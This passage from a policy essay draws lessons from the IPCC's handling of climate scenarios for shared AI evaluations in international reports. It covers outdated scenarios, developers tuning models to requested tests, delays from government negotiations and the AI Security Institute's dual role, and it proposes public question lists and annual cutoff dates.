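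The same history also gives reasons for caution. Experiments for the IPCC took up time that centres needed for research, and a scenario can stay in use after its assumptions are outdated. Dingley and colleagues report that the designers of CMIP7's scenarios now consider the highest emissions in CMIP6 implausible. Developers could target an AI test requested in an international report, as they do popular benchmarks, and the report's writers might be slow to admit that the test no longer measured much.

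Steering would also bring governments into the choice of tests. Governments agree on the outlines of the IPCC's reports before writing starts, as they did for the seventh assessment in February 2025, according to the IPCC's *AR7 Climate Change*. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that this meeting ran more than 30 hours over schedule without settling the timetable. If a shared AI evaluation had to wait for such agreement, developers might replace their models twice before anyone tested them.

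Testing models and assessing the results are harder to separate in AI than in climate science, because fewer people have the expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*. This gives the report's writers good technical support, but it could make them reluctant to criticise the institute's tests.

The IPCC's handling of scenarios suggests a workable compromise. It produced the scenarios for its third report itself, but in 2006 it decided to leave that job to researchers and only encourage and assess their work. The AI bodies could similarly end each report with a public list of questions they could not answer from the evidence. The panel running the shared evaluation would have to reply to each question by adding a test or explaining why not, but it would keep control of the design.

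The assessment bodies could also announce a cutoff date each year, perhaps 1 September for a February report, and use whatever results were in the archive that day. Developers would keep testing each model when they released it, and results that missed the cutoff would go into the next update. Testing could continue even if governments argued for months about when to publish, as they have in the IPCC.
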